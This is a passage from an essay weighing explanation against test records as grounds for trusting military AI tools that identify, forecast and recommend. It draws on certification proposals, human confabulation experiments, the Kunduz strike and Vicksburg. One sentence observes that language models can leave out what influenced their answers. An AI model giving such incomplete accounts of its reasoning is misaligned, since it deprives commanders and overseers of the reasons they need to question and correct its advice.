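Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field certify AI systems. Review panels would test a system's outputs against the field's standards, and audit trails would record the system's accuracy in different conditions. Other people could then rely on the system because they trust the experts, as patients take prescribed drugs without understanding the pharmacology.

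The comparison with medicine is useful partly because it shows how much evidence certification needs. Regulators usually approve a drug after randomised trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that escorts cut the attack rate from 30% to 20%, a force would have to randomly assign about 290 convoys to travel with an escort and 290 to travel without one. A large headquarters could in principle run such a trial, but nobody could run one for an invasion.

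Doctors also normally tell patients what a drug is likely to do, what side effects it may have and what the alternatives are. Cox wants something similar from a tool that recommends a decision. Patients need to know a drug's expected effects even if they don't understand its chemistry.

One case that Afroogh and colleagues cite shows that explanations can do harm, but also that an accuracy test may not be enough. Explanations of a model for predicting sepsis led doctors to rely on it too much, and the model was later found to have learned patterns in the hospital's workflow rather than the course of the disease. Such a model could pass an accuracy test in that hospital and then fail in one with different routines. To catch this, testers would need either trials in many hospitals or some way to find out what the model relied on. Afroogh and colleagues allow for the second option, since they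 want developers to keep studying the insides of models.

Another argument for relying on testing is that explainable models may be less accurate. According to the Lieber Institute post, this trade-off is a common belief, but opaque models may or may not perform better. Even if they do, the choice depends on what users do with the explanations. Suppose an opaque detector is wrong in 5% of cases and an explainable one in 10%. If the explanations help users catch half of the errors without rejecting any correct answers, both detectors end up with a 5% error rate. If users catch fewer, the force should choose the opaque detector.

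### People explain themselves badly too

Requiring an AI to explain its recommendations can look like a double standard, because people can give confident but false accounts of their own choices. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes experiments that show this. In one, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said that their mother used it or that they liked the box, and nobody mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the one they had not chosen. They noticed only a quarter of these switches, and when they missed one, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

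Kovite hopes that explainable AI could be easier to correct than people are, because it might give an accurate account of what it did. She sees this as a reason to expect more from software than from officers, though that may seem unfair if armed forces accept decisions from officers who can't faithfully report their own reasons. Language models have since raised some doubt about her hope, because they too can leave out what influenced their answers.

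One of her cases also shows that stated reasons can be useful even if they aren't faithful. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. Its crew had been sent to strike a similar building nearby. Before the attack, a crew member asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine people there were therefore hostile.

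In that reply, the speaker assumed that the crew were looking at the right compound, which was the point in doubt. Whether or not the reply described how he had reached his conclusion, a careful listener could have noticed the assumption in seconds and asked for another description of the target. This is a good reason to require people and tools to give reasons for their conclusions, provided someone has the time and authority to question them.

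### Why a good record doesn't settle whether a plan is good

*Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, explains why testing works better for some outputs than for others (Pfaff, 2026). If a tool identifies a tank, an operator can look at the sensor data and confirm it. After enough of these checks, the tool's record is a sound basis for trust. Operators can't check a plan this way in advance, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

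The small number of cases makes this worse, since few commanders will see even ten comparable campaigns. Suppose one planning tool's operations succeed 70% of the time and another's 60%, on problems of equal difficulty. After ten operations each, the worse tool has a 40% chance of having at least as many successes as the better one.

A tool can build a good record on a spurious correlation. Suppose it recommends that convoys leave at four in the afternoon because those that did so all winter arrived safely. They were safe because fog grounded the fighters' drones at that hour. The tool's record is perfect until spring, when the fog lifts and the advice becomes dangerous. An officer who knew only the record would have no warning. If the tool had also displayed the pattern behind its advice, she might have asked why convoys leaving at four arrived safely.

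Pfaff therefore criticises trusting software on the basis of its test results, robustness, history and expert approval. These indicators describe the software's outputs rather than the process that produces them, and they offer little assurance about situations the system has never encountered. That is a serious weakness in war, because an enemy has good reason to create such situations.

He writes that commanders "do not need total explainability" because they already use many tools they don't fully understand. He would rather judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its surroundings. A good arrangement makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps the staff form and test hypotheses, and improves with feedback.

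Pfaff's proposal is risky in part because it draws on cognitive resonance, a measure of how closely a system's recommendations match the preferences and expectations of the person deciding. A tool that only repeated the commander's opinion would get a perfect score. Staffs would need a separate measure of whether the tool ever changes a commander's mind for good reason.

However, Pfaff also wants targeting software to model chains of cause and effect. Ideally, it would explain why destroying an enemy artillery battery is the best option. That would explain the recommendation but not the neural network, which is much the same distinction Cox proposed.

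### When the best plan is the hardest to explain

Requiring explanations would do harm if it ruled out the best plans. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the more original a machine's strategy is, the less a commander will understand it. Their best example is a move that the program AlphaGo made in a match of the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair warn that an explanation of such a move might resemble the story of Santa Claus, which satisfies a child but has nothing to do with how the presents arrived.

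Their military example is General Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched between two enemy forces. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster, but Grant captured the city. A commander who had insisted on a plan that made sense to Sherman would have missed the chance.

But Sherman understood the plan; he doubted that it would work. Much of his doubt was about whether an army could survive without secure supplies, and Grant had some evidence that it could. The previous December, after Confederate cavalry destroyed his depot at Holly Springs, his troops had fed themselves from the countryside. Pfaff suggests that Grant may also have been gambling under political pressure, which would be another ordinary reason for a surprising plan.

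Go offers a better example of a decision that people couldn't explain. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo's developers could test it over a very large number of complete games, which gave them good grounds to trust a move they didn't understand. A military tool would have the least test evidence for its most original plans. Vicksburg can't show a staff how often such plans succeed, because people tell the story only because the plan worked.

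Hill and Blair propose cross-checks instead of explanations. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, much as artillery crews compare firing data they calculated separately. If the systems agreed, the plan would go to the commander. If they disagreed, a person would look for the cause, such as bad data or a hidden bias.

This is a sensible way to catch errors, except those the systems share because they learned from the same histories. But it could also screen out the plans it is supposed to preserve, because an inventive plan that only one system finds will show up as a disagreement. It would be better to give that plan to the other systems and have them look for the enemy's best reply.

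Even a very original plan rests on claims that a staff can check. Suppose a tool recommends abandoning the supply line, and the army needs 60 tonnes of food and fodder a day. If foragers can bring in 40 tonnes a day and the wagons carry 200 tonnes, the army has ten days before it runs short. The commander can check those figures and decide whether ten days is long enough.

### Where the two sides agree

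Much of the dispute disappears once identifications, forecasts and recommendations are kept apart:

| Output | What tests can establish | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: "this is a launcher" | How often the tool is right, from many cases with known answers | Its record in this sector and a look at the image |
| Forecast: "30% chance of an attack" | Whether attacks follow about 30% of such forecasts | Any sign that conditions have changed since the tests |
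| Recommendation: "send an escort" | Whether the plan is feasible, and its average effect if similar decisions are common | The alternatives, the effect of each on the outcomes, and the assumptions behind those estimates |

Pfaff accepts past accuracy as a basis for trusting AI identifications. The Lieber Institute post, which makes the strongest case for explanation, says AI is most promising for telling military targets from civilians. Wood doubts that explanations do much for users, as do Afroogh and colleagues, but they all agree that engineers need to study how models work. None of these sources expects a commander to follow the calculations inside a neural network or proposes replacing testing with explanation.

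They still disagree about recommendations, and whether one needs an explanation probably depends on how often the decision comes up. A headquarters that sends out convoys every day could eventually collect enough evidence, with careful comparisons, to follow a tool's advice on escorts without an explanation each time. No such record could exist for an invasion. If a tool can't show how its invasion plan would change the likely outcomes compared with the alternatives, the commander should treat the plan as a suggestion, and the staff should develop their own justification for it before anyone acts on it.

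Some decisions leave no time to review an explanation. A ship's close-in defences may have seconds to stop a missile, so navies have to rely on testing. But these defences fire at objects whose speed and heading mark them as threats, and people chose which speeds and headings count. They can explain and debate that choice long before an attack.
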